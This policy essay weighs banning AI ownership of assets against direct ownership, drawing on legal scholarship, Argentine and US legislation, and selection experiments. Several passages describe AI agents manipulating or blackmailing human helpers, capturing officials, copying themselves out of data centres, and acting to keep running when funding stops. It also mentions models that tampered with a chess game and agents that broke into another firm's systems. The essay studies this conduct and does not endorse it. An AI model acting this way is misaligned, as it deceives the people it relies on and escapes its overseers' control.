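# Is AI that must recruit humans more dangerous than AI that owns assets outright?

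## AI that owns assets and AI that works through people

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Most now run on large language models. They can write and run code, send messages, deal with suppliers and, given access to money, spend it. An agent that does this for long needs resources, especially computing power, but also accounts, data and the services that firms sell. Property law partly determines how it may get them. In most legal systems, only a "person" can own things, sign contracts or appear in court, and a person is either a human or an organisation, such as a company, that the law gives similar standing.

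Some people want a permanent ownership ban, a rule that no AI system may hold property, accounts or shares in its own right. Under the ban, an AI system could still use resources, but only through a human intermediary, meaning a person who holds assets, signs or acts for it, knowingly or not. The alternative is direct ownership, where an AI system, or a legal entity with no human behind it, holds property in its own name.

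Those who favour a ban on AI owning assets see the need for people as a safeguard, because people can refuse, go to the police and be sued. Opponents worry that a ban would favour the systems that are best at getting people to do things for them. Some of that skill is honest persuasion, but some may be manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A system that can manipulate people could later do the same to officials and overseers. No single work seems to set out the whole dispute, which is spread across law reviews, policy essays, online forums and experiments on persuasion.

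### Owning and controlling

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood, distinguishes "thin" from "thick" legal personhood. Thin personhood, which companies and a few rivers have, is chiefly the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Thick personhood adds political rights such as the vote. The dispute over assets concerns only the thin kind, since an AI system could own a server without having the right to vote.

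An AI agent can control assets whatever the law says about ownership, and cryptocurrency is the clearest case. Whoever has a crypto wallet's private key, which is a secret number, can move the funds, and the network checks nothing else. An agent with the only copy of the key therefore controls the money. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites a 2014 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that banks could also let accounts transact with one another on proof of a passcode, with no functional need for a named holder.

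An owner can sue to recover stolen money and can be sued by creditors over unpaid debts. An agent that merely controls a wallet has neither this protection nor this exposure. A ban on AI ownership therefore removes the agent's legal backing but doesn't by itself remove its control of the wallet. How much the ban constrains the agent depends on whether the firms that sell what it needs require a named human or company as the customer.

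Fagan uses old property doctrines to decide who owns an agent that runs by itself. If someone can trace the agent to a maker or operator, accession (ownership by connection) gives it to that party. If nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or firm, the agent is "untethered", and first possession gives it to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If custody costs more than it is worth, Fagan would have governments or charities pay a bounty. The scheme is tidy, but it relies on somebody getting into the system, which may be the hard part.

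### The law in late 2026

Idaho's legislature acted first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and preserves the standing of corporations and other entities that state law recognised before July 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a more careful text, Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which bars any court, legislature or rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Its definition covers the rights and obligations of an individual and also those "of a person other than an individual", so it also excludes the thinner kind of personhood that corporations have. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged the Utah law on separation-of-powers grounds. The case was still pending in June 2026, when Tony Rost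 surveyed the field in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Rost counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted measures of this type. He lists North Dakota's measure as enacted, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), a law review study of the Idaho and Utah statutes, reports that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition and passed only a general definition of "person". He lists Tennessee's as pending, but a measure excluding AI, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code became law on 28 April, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and then died in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel was preparing a bill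 in September that would also stop defendants from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

The Idaho and Utah statutes bar AI systems from owning assets only by implication, since something without the rights of a person cannot hold title. Neither statute prevents a human from forming a company and letting an agent run it. Liebman stresses that both leave corporate personhood intact, and notes Linda Halsey's earlier argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI.

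An Ohio bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, comes much closer to a true ownership ban. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. Everything an AI system generates or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". That phrase doesn't settle who owns the property when the developer, deployer and operator are different parties. The bill is unlikely to pass before the mid-December deadline. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the House technology committee and says in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the AI bills before the committee is ready for a vote.

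In a June 2026 *Financial Times* article, Argentine President Javier Milei announced legislation for "non-human corporations" that AI agents and robots would operate. Historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that such companies would give AI a "master key" to financial and political systems (Buenos Aires Times, *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, 2026).

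Milei's category appears in a rewrite of the companies law that Argentina's executive sent to Congress on 29 May. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*, published days later, says that the bill Argentina filed leaves the category out, but it is referring to a separate bill, the so-called Super RIGI, and may be right about that one. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes the rewrite's definition of an "automated company" (*Sociedad Automatizada*), which pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or human resources for ordinary operation. The company would be liable for damage with its own assets. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, it would also have to carry the word "Automated" in its name. The bill also creates a form for decentralised autonomous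 organisations (DAOs), which run wholly or partly on programmed rules and blockchain records.

So the category exists in a narrower form. Mentat describes Milei's article as requiring no human shareholder, owner or director. The bill removes the need for employees, and iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the original text even let AI agents fill the board. But Marval's summary refers throughout to shareholders and partners, and a company without employees can still have owners. A DAO may come closer to having none. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, a report for the news agency EFE, notes that AI agents could create the protocol on which a DAO's governance depends.

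Pessarini also writes that the bill gives AI itself legal personality. iProfesional instead treats the company as the legal person that has the rights, duties and assets, which fits the quoted definition better. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the Senate committee debate restarted in August. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc there, said it would seek changes to require responsible humans. The bill has not passed, and it was still in committee in late September. Existing Argentine law requires a company to have people, either as members or as representatives of a member that is a company, according to El Cronista. No other country has a comprehensive framework for companies that AI runs by itself, if Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* is right. Direct ownership in the full sense therefore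 remains hypothetical, but companies whose human shareholder may do nothing after signing the papers exist, or could soon exist.

### Four kinds of intermediary

A shareholder like that is hard to tell apart from a nominee, which is one reason the phrase "working through people" is too loose. People who act for an AI system differ in what they know and what they stand to lose, and both affect how likely they are to stop it.

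A **hired worker** does one task for pay, such as passing an identity check, collecting a parcel or making a phone call. The worker often doesn't know the task's purpose and may not know that the client is a program. Because each job is small, a worker who refuses loses little beyond the fee and perhaps an account on the platform that arranged it, but the refusal also does little to stop the agent, which can ask someone else.

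A **nominee** is the owner or director on paper while another party makes the decisions. Nominees know they are lending their name, though they may believe the party instructing them is human. They can lose a great deal, since they are the ones who face tax demands, lawsuits and fraud charges. They also have the most leverage. The money in the account is legally theirs, or at least the bank will treat it as theirs, and if a nominee takes it, the agent cannot go to court to get it back. This makes the nominee a chokepoint, a step that cannot go ahead unless a particular person or firm agrees.

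The **devoted follower** usually knows that the other party is an AI system and helps for that reason. Brakel mentions the "Save 4o" campaign of early 2026, in which users protested against OpenAI's replacement of its 4o model with newer ones, and a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that over a hundred people attended. Both episodes show that some people feel attached enough to act, though neither shows an AI system recruiting anyone. A follower can lose money and reputation, but may care most about losing the relationship, which reporting the system would end. Fear of liability probably influences a follower less than it does a nominee.

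The fourth kind is the **official or overseer who is won over**, such as a regulator, a bank's compliance officer, or an engineer with the power to shut the system down. Unlike the other three, who contribute their own labour, name or money, an official contributes the authority of an institution, and can waive a rule for everyone as well as break it once. Officials generally know the rules and what they are dealing with, and they risk their job and in some cases prison. When an official comes to serve the party that the institution is meant to check, the result is called capture.

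### Selection and strategic adaptation

The claim that a ban "favours" manipulative AI can mean two things. One is selection, a three-step process in which some kinds of AI system become more common because they get more resources, copies or users.

1. **Variation.** Developers release many models, and users set them up in many ways, so agents differ in how they deal with people.
2. **Unequal success.** Some of these agents get more money, users or computing power than others.
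3. **Copying.** Developers build the next version on the one that sold, users pass on the set-up that worked, or the agents themselves start new copies.

No agent has to intend any of this. In a hypothetical example from Fagan that involves no persuasion, the owner of an automated tax-filing service becomes untraceable, so the service's income escapes tax. It can then undercut identical services whose owners pay, and over time the traceable services decline. Ownerlessness spreads because the tax system happens to reward it. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's point that agents can already spawn other agents without a human telling them to, which would let copying continue without developers or users.

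Strategic adaptation, unlike selection, doesn't require a population. A single system can change its plan to get around a rule. If its account is closed, for example, it can look for someone who has one, all within an afternoon. An experimenter can catch strategic adaptation in one test run, while selection shows up only in which systems become common over months or years. Limits on copying would slow selection but would do nothing about an agent that works out the trick for itself.

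### One computing bill under both regimes

Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter, in which an agent collects articles from the web, arranges them into an email and sends it to subscribers. Suppose the agent's server and language model access cost $300 a month, and subscriptions bring in $350.

Under direct ownership, the subscriptions go into the agent's own account, the agent pays the host, and $50 stays as a reserve. The agent still depends on people, since subscribers can cancel and the bank or the host can drop it as a customer, but nobody has to lend it a name or approve the payment. If subscriptions fall to $250, the reserve drains, the host eventually cuts the agent off, and its creditors can claim whatever is left.

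Under an ownership ban, a firm would ordinarily deploy the agent, own the subscriptions, and pay the bill for as long as it thinks the newsletter worth having, which is what supporters of a ban want. If the firm stops paying and the agent acts to keep itself running, it could hire a worker to set up a payment once, though it would need something to pay the worker with. A nominee could open an account and sign the hosting contract, but could stop paying or take the money in any later month. A follower could pay the $300 out of wages. Someone at the hosting company with authority over billing could write off the debt. Or the agent could use a crypto wallet whose key it holds, if it finds a host that accepts crypto without checking who the customer is, and the ban would not prevent this.

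An invented example shows how selection would favour agents that are better at getting human help. Suppose 1,000 agents must each find a person to cover their bill every month, and shut down permanently the first time they fail. Half of them succeed in 90% of months and the other half in 60%. After *n* months, the expected ratio of the first group to the second is (0.9/0.6)ⁿ, or 1.5ⁿ. After six months, about 266 of the first group and 23 of the second remain, so the agents that are better at getting help make up 92% of the population, up from half, though no agent has changed its behaviour. If the survivors copy themselves at equal rates, that share stays the same.

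The calculation doesn't account for why the first group succeeds. The same ratio could mean that the ban has selected for agents that flatter lonely people, or for agents that write better newsletters, which people are glad to pay for. Direct ownership selects too, favoring agents that bring in more than $300 a month, and some of those may do so by misleading their subscribers.

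## The case that needing human help keeps AI in check

An AI agent that gets someone to pay its $300 bill depends on a person who can stop paying, ask questions or go to the police. Supporters of a ban on AI owning assets base their case on that dependence. Refusal, reporting and the fear of punishment fail in different circumstances, so a ban could preserve one of these checks and lose another.

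The most developed version of the case comes from company law. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, warned about companies and partnerships controlled by a program, where no human takes part in decisions or can still modify the program. Property held by such an entity counts as direct ownership. Shawn Bayern, the legal scholar behind the argument about passcodes and bank accounts, had already worked out how to create one. A founder forms two companies, makes each the only member of the other, gives a program control of both and withdraws. LoPucki, a law professor, tried a related step by setting up a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and left its management to another company. The state accepted it.

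### Steps that need a person

LoPucki's example is a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom to decrypt them. It may need no legal standing to commit the crime or collect the money in bitcoin, but spending the money is harder. Without an identity that others will accept, the program can't lease a building, open a bank account, make contracts with legitimate businesses, sue anyone, or order goods from Amazon. Using a false human identity involves fraud that someone may expose at any time, and business partners expect to see the same human more than once. LoPucki concludes that such a program would be stuck in the criminal economy, where deals are riskier and less efficient.

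A program that controls a company avoids the difficulty. It can lawfully form other companies and send a different employee to each meeting, since firms routinely change their staff. Under a ban that covered companies as well as programs, it would need a consenting human for each of those steps. A bank might ask where the money came from, and a landlord might ask for references. The program couldn't get a building if nobody would sign the lease, however much bitcoin it held. The Idaho and Utah statutes wouldn't achieve this, because they don't restrict companies.

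Many countries already have such a chokepoint because they require companies to have a human officer. For each of eight jurisdictions, LoPucki checked the rules for the company type that a program could most easily control. The Cayman Islands and the Ras Al Khaimah free zone in the United Arab Emirates required no human officer, while Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Japan, India and China required at least one. The requirement is often weak. In Britain, for example, two corporate directors could outvote the human one. Switzerland and China were stricter. Swiss managing directors have duties that the company can't take away, and the supervisor of a Chinese company serves a three-year term.

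LoPucki's own evidence on nominees is the strongest evidence against the chokepoint argument. Businesses in offshore centres supply obedient directors, and press investigators found two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Standard contracts oblige the nominee to follow instructions and to resign on request. A majority shareholder of a Delaware corporation can dismiss any director in writing, without notice. Someone with 4,000 directorships can hardly know what each company does, and so never has occasion to refuse.

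Large public companies are harder to control in this way. Investors expect prominent directors, and American law requires anyone with more than 5% of the shares to disclose their identity and voting power. LoPucki thinks a program would have to commit securities fraud to control such a company without revealing that it is a program. He doesn't expect the directors to be much of an obstacle, though, since the job pays $200,000 to $400,000 a year for four to eight meetings.

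Some agents can do without most of these signatures. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys and run on decentralised networks and in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Such an agent can pay for computing power without a bank account or a conventional hosting company, but it still can't lease the building. Chokepoints therefore restrain plans that involve land, goods, staff or large sums of ordinary money much more than plans that involve only computing.

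### People who can report

An agent that is refused can ask somebody else, so the greater risk to it is that someone it asks will report it. Suppose each person it approaches agrees with probability *a*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise declines. If a single report ends the plan, the chance of filling one role before anybody reports it is *a*/(*a* + *r*), and the chance of filling *k* roles is that fraction raised to the power *k*. With invented values of 10% for *a* and 2% for *r*, the agent fills one role 83% of the time, five roles 40% of the time and ten roles 16% of the time.

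The 88% of people who merely decline slow the agent down but don't change the result. That depends on the ratio of people who would help to people who would report the agent, and on how many people the plan needs. How often real recruits report is an empirical question, but the formula at least shows why supporters of a ban put so much weight on plans that need many people.

It also leaves out people who accept and later have second thoughts. They may matter more than those who decline, since they know more. A nominee sees the bank statements, and a courier knows the address. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, identifies the absence of such people as a danger, because a small group could develop weapons with AI systems alone, "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

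LoPucki adds that recruiting is slow for anyone who has something to hide. To run a second company through a human, a program must search for a candidate, work out what would motivate them and trust a stranger it can't easily assess. If it reuses the first human instead, a court has grounds to treat the companies as one.

### Someone the law can punish

Bayern saw few drawbacks in companies with no human members, because he thought a program could already do nearly as much through "a single willing collaborator". LoPucki disagrees because that collaborator is human. A government can threaten a human with prison, and friends, relatives and colleagues can make life unpleasant for someone whose company does abhorrent things. Virtually any human would stop somewhere short of complete ruthlessness, whereas a program may understand the harm it does and be indifferent to it. LoPucki accepts that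 the law might deter a program from using a particular method, but he thinks it can never deter one from its goal.

Copying makes this worse because a program can form a new company and copy itself into it, while a human who runs a company has to move physically to escape a jurisdiction. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban companies of this kind. A program with a company in all ten would have one survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Governments tend to copy one another's laws, so the decisions would probably be linked and the program's chances somewhat lower.

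LoPucki's comparison is weak because it sets a program with no human against a company whose human is really in charge, and many human intermediaries have no such control. Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who, under its operating agreement, can act only unanimously, if at all. Members with so little power are almost no check on an AI, because they can hardly refuse it anything. A nominee who signs documents is a slightly stronger check, because a prosecutor can at least question and charge them.

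Liability affects the AI system only indirectly. The threat of prison leads helpers to decline or ask for more money, which makes help scarcer and more expensive for the system, though the same threat can stop a guilty helper from going to the police. Founders face this threat too, but according to LoPucki, a founder could give a program a general goal such as maximising returns and surrender control at launch, leaving prosecutors unable to prove intent when the program later commits a crime. A rule that some human must always own the assets makes it harder to escape liability this way.

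Bayern has since written that one reaction to his method was "honest horror", and he left the overall benefits and dangers of such companies for another time. The argument between the two therefore doesn't reach the overall comparison needed to choose between a ban and direct ownership.

### Harari, Milei and the threat of bankruptcy

Harari extends the liability argument from crime to ordinary business in his objection to Milei's initiative on "non-human corporations". He calls legal personhood the "master key". La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* quotes him as saying that such companies could presumably own assets, hire employees, sue and even donate to political campaigns, with no human taking part or answering for the results. He expects them to become experts in legal loopholes. Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a machine translation of his article, cites as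 evidence an experiment in which advanced AI models that were losing to a strong chess engine repeatedly tampered with the game.

Harari's main point is that a human chief executive fears bankruptcy on the company's behalf but, as a living creature, fears ten years in prison even more, whereas an AI chief executive would fear only bankruptcy. Since bankruptcy would amount to the AI's disappearance, he presumes that the AI would do anything to avoid it.

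Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company, an early company with limited liability, for making Amsterdam rich. Harari replies that in 1619 the same company burned the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, and built the capital of an empire on the site. This is a good reply to Milei but awkward for Harari, because humans ran the company and could have gone to prison. That risk did not protect Jayakarta, presumably because no court with power over them wanted to imprison them.

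According to the Buenos Aires Herald, Milei answers that corporations cannot be jailed either, and that legal systems instead fine them, take their assets or dissolve them. He argues that bankruptcy and confiscation would also deter an AI agent that values its survival, continuity or resources, and that an agent able to calculate consequences precisely might be more cautious than a human. He adds that AI-run organisations may emerge whether or not the law recognises them, and that recognition would give the authorities clear powers to monitor them and seize their assets.

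The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because a fined corporation has executives whom a court can jail and shareholders who lose money. Milei's conclusion also depends heavily on his "if". soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* sets out three conditions for the prospect of losing money to restrain anyone: they must have a persistent identity, place a high value on money, and face a credible legal threat to their assets. A program that can copy itself and move its bitcoin into a new company before a court rules against it fails the first condition and probably the last.

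Harari and Milei both start from an agent that fears liquidation, but they draw opposite conclusions. Both could be right about the same company at different times. While the company is solvent, it has a reason to obey the law because it has something to lose. Once it is about to fail, another fine costs it nothing, and a fraud that might save it looks attractive. Human managers face the same temptation, but they can still be tried after the company is gone.

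Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a middle option, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would hold the computing power and other resources the systems need. They predict that the systems in charge would therefore want to share control only with others that have the same goals, and that over time the company would develop stable goals and respond sensibly to liability. If this worked, it would supply the persistent identity that Milei's argument needs, and it would be compatible with a ban on AI ownership. But the prediction is theoretical, and an owner who only holds shares isn't much of a check on the AI systems.

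Milei does have support for his claim that such organisations will appear anyway. Bayern thinks only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them, since a company formed in one permissive place can generally operate elsewhere. LoPucki, the scholar most alarmed by direct ownership, would forbid them but considers them almost impossible to regulate while governments compete to sell company registrations.

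### An AI system as a lawful employer

An AI system that owned assets directly would still need people. Bayern describes a program that runs vending machines. It hires someone to install and stock each machine, checks that they have done the work, and pays them in bitcoin. LoPucki expects that employees of a company controlled by a program could open the company's bank accounts, meet its customers and appear in court for it. A ban on direct ownership may leave the number of people involved much the same, but it would change what those people would have to report.

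If the law forbids people to hold accounts in their own names on an AI agent's instructions, a bookkeeper who does so can go to the authorities without finding out what the money is for, because the arrangement is itself an offence. If AI systems can own assets directly, the same bookkeeper works for a lawful employer, and the fact that it is an AI system gives her no reason to report it. She can still report fraud, but she has to recognise it first. An AI system preparing to do harm in a few years' time might spend those years buying servers, hiring lobbyists and renting offices, all of which would look like ordinary business.

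This seems to me the best reason to prefer a ban, but it depends on how the ban is worded.

If the law only bars AI systems from owning things, the bookkeeper who holds an account for one is legally the account's owner, taking advice from a program. She would then have little more to report than an employee would. The argument works only if the law also bans holding assets on an AI system's behalf, or at least requires people to disclose it.

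### Dependence on large numbers of people

Two broader works give the case historical support, although neither is about AI systems that recruit people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Governments needed taxpayers, educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Officials use discretion in applying the rules, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and so can listen to them less.

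Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will replace people in all of these roles without any AI system plotting it. Ownership matters because owners can spend. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, so firms mostly make what humans want. As AI systems command more resources, markets may increasingly serve them instead. Banning AI ownership would help, because income would have to go to some human. But it wouldn't be enough, since Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which people still own capital and live well on it but have lost their say in economic decisions.

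Forethought applies similar reasoning to seizures of power. Even dictators rely on others, and anyone staging a coup today has to convince soldiers to cooperate. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Military robots that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle.

These arguments support an ownership ban less than they first appear to. A government that needs most of its population to pay taxes can't replace everyone who objects, but an agent that needs one nominee can choose from millions of people and only has to find one who is greedy, careless or easily fooled. Forethought acknowledges that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, when they could keep other forces from intervening. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that societies which depended entirely on human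 cooperation have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Needing people has restrained power best when it meant needing a great many of them. A ban on AI ownership doesn't create that kind of need, and it doesn't stop a human-owned firm from replacing its whole staff with software.

### What the helpers must know and be able to do

The case for a ban assumes that intermediaries know whom they serve, but hired workers and some nominees may not. The standard contracts for nominee directors mention only an "authorized person" who gives the instructions. LoPucki's algorithmic entities could hide their nature from the people they deal with, and so could an agent working through a chain of human helpers who each know only the next. Such a helper may still refuse an obviously criminal job, but can't object to working for a machine without knowing that the client is one.

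The helpers must also be free to leave. Leaving is easy for a courier and much harder for a devoted follower. A nominee who resigns still has to answer for whatever they signed, and may have come to rely on the fees. An agent that knows about a helper's earlier offence can threaten to reveal it. Even when leaving is easy, it constrains the agent only if a replacement is hard to find. The clauses that let a nominee director resign on request exist for the benefit of the person giving the instructions.

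Finally, helpers need someone to report to. If a firm deployed the agent and still wants to control it, a helper who can identify the firm can report to it. An untethered agent has no such firm. The police may not see a crime in a man paying a program's server bill, and a law that only denies AI systems personhood gives them no obvious reason to. In the invented example of a plan with five roles, the agent succeeded 40% of the time when any report would end the plan. If only one report in ten led anyone to act, it would succeed about 91% of the time, even if just as many people reported it.

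## The case that ownership bans favour manipulative AI

Supporters of an ownership ban count on some of the people an agent approaches to refuse or report it, but opponents focus on the agents that keep running. If agents can get money and computing power only through people, those that last will mostly be the ones people help, and some of those will have got that help by lying or exploiting someone's loneliness.

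The argument is a chain of five links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. A ban leaves people as the way to resources. This is an inference from what a ban would forbid, and cryptocurrency makes it only partly true.
2. Agents that win people over get more. Experimenters have observed this, mostly with simulated people.
3. Developers, users or the agents themselves keep and copy the successful agents. Experimenters have observed this in small artificial markets, but that a ban would set it off is an inference.
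4. The same skill works on officials and overseers. This is an assumption for now, since officials usually know more than ordinary customers and have more to lose.
5. An AI system that wins over enough officials captures their institution. This is also an assumption, and a few corrupt officials don't amount to capture.

The chain can also work without the third link. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that agents with goals of their own will seek autonomy. They might copy themselves out of their data centre, or persuade people to grant them narrow permissions or even the right to own property and make contracts. This would be strategic adaptation, which requires an agent that wants something the ban denies it.

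### Getting resources from people

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that could earn their own living, and points to services that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency. An agent with its own wallet can buy access from such a service without anyone's help. Among such agents, a ban would favour those good at finding sellers who don't check their customers, which is a different skill from persuasion.

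An agent with a wallet still depends on people, though. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)*, a survey, points out that whoever operates an agent's servers can shut them down, however much money the agent has. Qu and colleagues describe the same weakness in agents that pay their own costs but run on a single host. An agent that wants a bank account also needs a person to open it, although it could simply pay someone to do so, as soniafpearson remarks. So the first link is weakest for agents that need only computing.

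The best evidence for the second link comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Another model, playing twenty people with different personalities, chose between pairs of these messages, and El and Zou trained the two models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The trained models' win rates against their untrained versions ranged from barely above 50 percent to 57.5 percent. In 9 of 10 cases, they also became more likely to misrepresent products, spread disinformation, use populist rhetoric or encourage harmful behaviour, even when instructed to stay truthful.

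El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This result supports the second link, but it is weaker evidence of manipulation than the title suggests. The share of that model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. That increase can hardly explain a preference six points above an even split, so most of the model's added appeal must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. The other model's social media posts are more worrying, because their rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

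A person also gives up nothing by choosing between two product descriptions. It is unclear whether the same training would help an agent persuade someone to lend it their name for a year.

### Which agents get copied

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies selection among AI agents in a small market. Each run had twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a task. For 25 rounds the agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units of currency. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token, or fragment of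 a word, that it wrote.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second, where payment did not directly depend on accuracy. It fell because agents that write out less of their working get more sums wrong, and in eight of ten runs all the agents in the final round descended from a single founder. The agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so none of them can have been scheming. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, accuracy also rose, from 38% to 67%. That change wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but rewording alone may explain some of the rise in the first market.

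A ban on AI owning assets would similarly reward AI for getting help from people, which might unintentionally make it less honest. The size of this effect would depend on how closely persuasiveness and dishonesty are linked. Length and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.82) among Pilgrim's agents, but the link between persuasiveness and dishonesty looks much looser in El and Zou's sales test.

An experiment by Ying and colleagues, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, comes closer to the trait in question. Agents bid against each other for contracts and came to win more by misrepresenting their abilities. But each agent did this by reflecting on its results and rewriting its own instructions, so the experiment shows strategic adaptation.

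In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each system gets. A system's reproductive success is the sum *f* = *f*<sub>C</sub> + *f*<sub>D</sub>, where *f*<sub>C</sub> comes from genuine capability and *f*<sub>D</sub> from deceiving the people who judge it. Harris assumes that reproductive success has an upper limit and that every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes further copies of itself. Under these assumptions, *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> each rise to their highest reachable level, so selection maximises deception as well as capability.

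Harris suggests basing copying on objective tests instead of human judgment. A ban does the opposite, because an agent's next month of computing depends on what some person thinks of it. Direct ownership doesn't satisfy Harris's condition either, since an agent that sells things can deceive its customers too. The model also leaves out people's reactions. If helpers hear about frauds and become warier, agents gain less from deception, and the second part of the sum shrinks.

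Catching manipulators some of the time might not be enough, if *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) is right about how copied agents evolve. In its example, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. A family of copies that all make the same choice dies out the first time the other choice is rewarded. The fastest-growing family has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though any single copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

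Suppose an agent's task is to get money from a helper, and a rule forbids manipulation. If enforcement wiped out every manipulator in one generation out of five, selection would favour agents that manipulate people four times out of five. Manipulation would disappear only if it never succeeded. This result assumes that all copies of an agent face the same outcome at once and that success is all or nothing, and neither is quite true of agents working with different helpers. Developers could also break the third link for their own agents by building in a prohibition that later experience can't change, though Brennan and colleagues warn that such a prohibition can be harmful if it is mistaken.

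Whether selection favours manipulative AI also depends on who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. It argues that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) uses the same distinction to argue that selection alone doesn't make AI selfish or dangerous.

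An ownership ban could make AI agents depend on people who deliberately select among them or on people who don't. A firm that compares three agents and renews its contract with the most useful one acts like a breeder, and a ban that put such firms in charge would be reassuring. A lonely person who pays an agent's bill sets no criteria and may never compare it with anything, so for the agent that person is just part of the environment. Opponents of a ban have people like this in mind, while supporters tend to think of the firms.

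A small version of self-funded copying already exists. *Agent Inheritance Protocol (2026)* describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which language-model agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. Researchers who studied it found that some agents survived, others died out, and agents exploited quirks of the platform. Some observers also point to AI personas that spread as users pass them on.

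Spore.fun complicates the case against a ban, however, because it shows that selection for popularity can start without one. Its agents control their own money, yet they still depend on winning people over, because a token is worth something only if somebody buys it. Qu and colleagues add that most projects of this kind rely on issuing such "meme coins".

### Crime and the War on Drugs

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made a related argument about crime in September 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He starts with the July break-in, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Those agents kept running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have shut them down at any time. Ball expects later agents to rent their own computing power and have no human owner, and he considers this inevitable whatever governments do.

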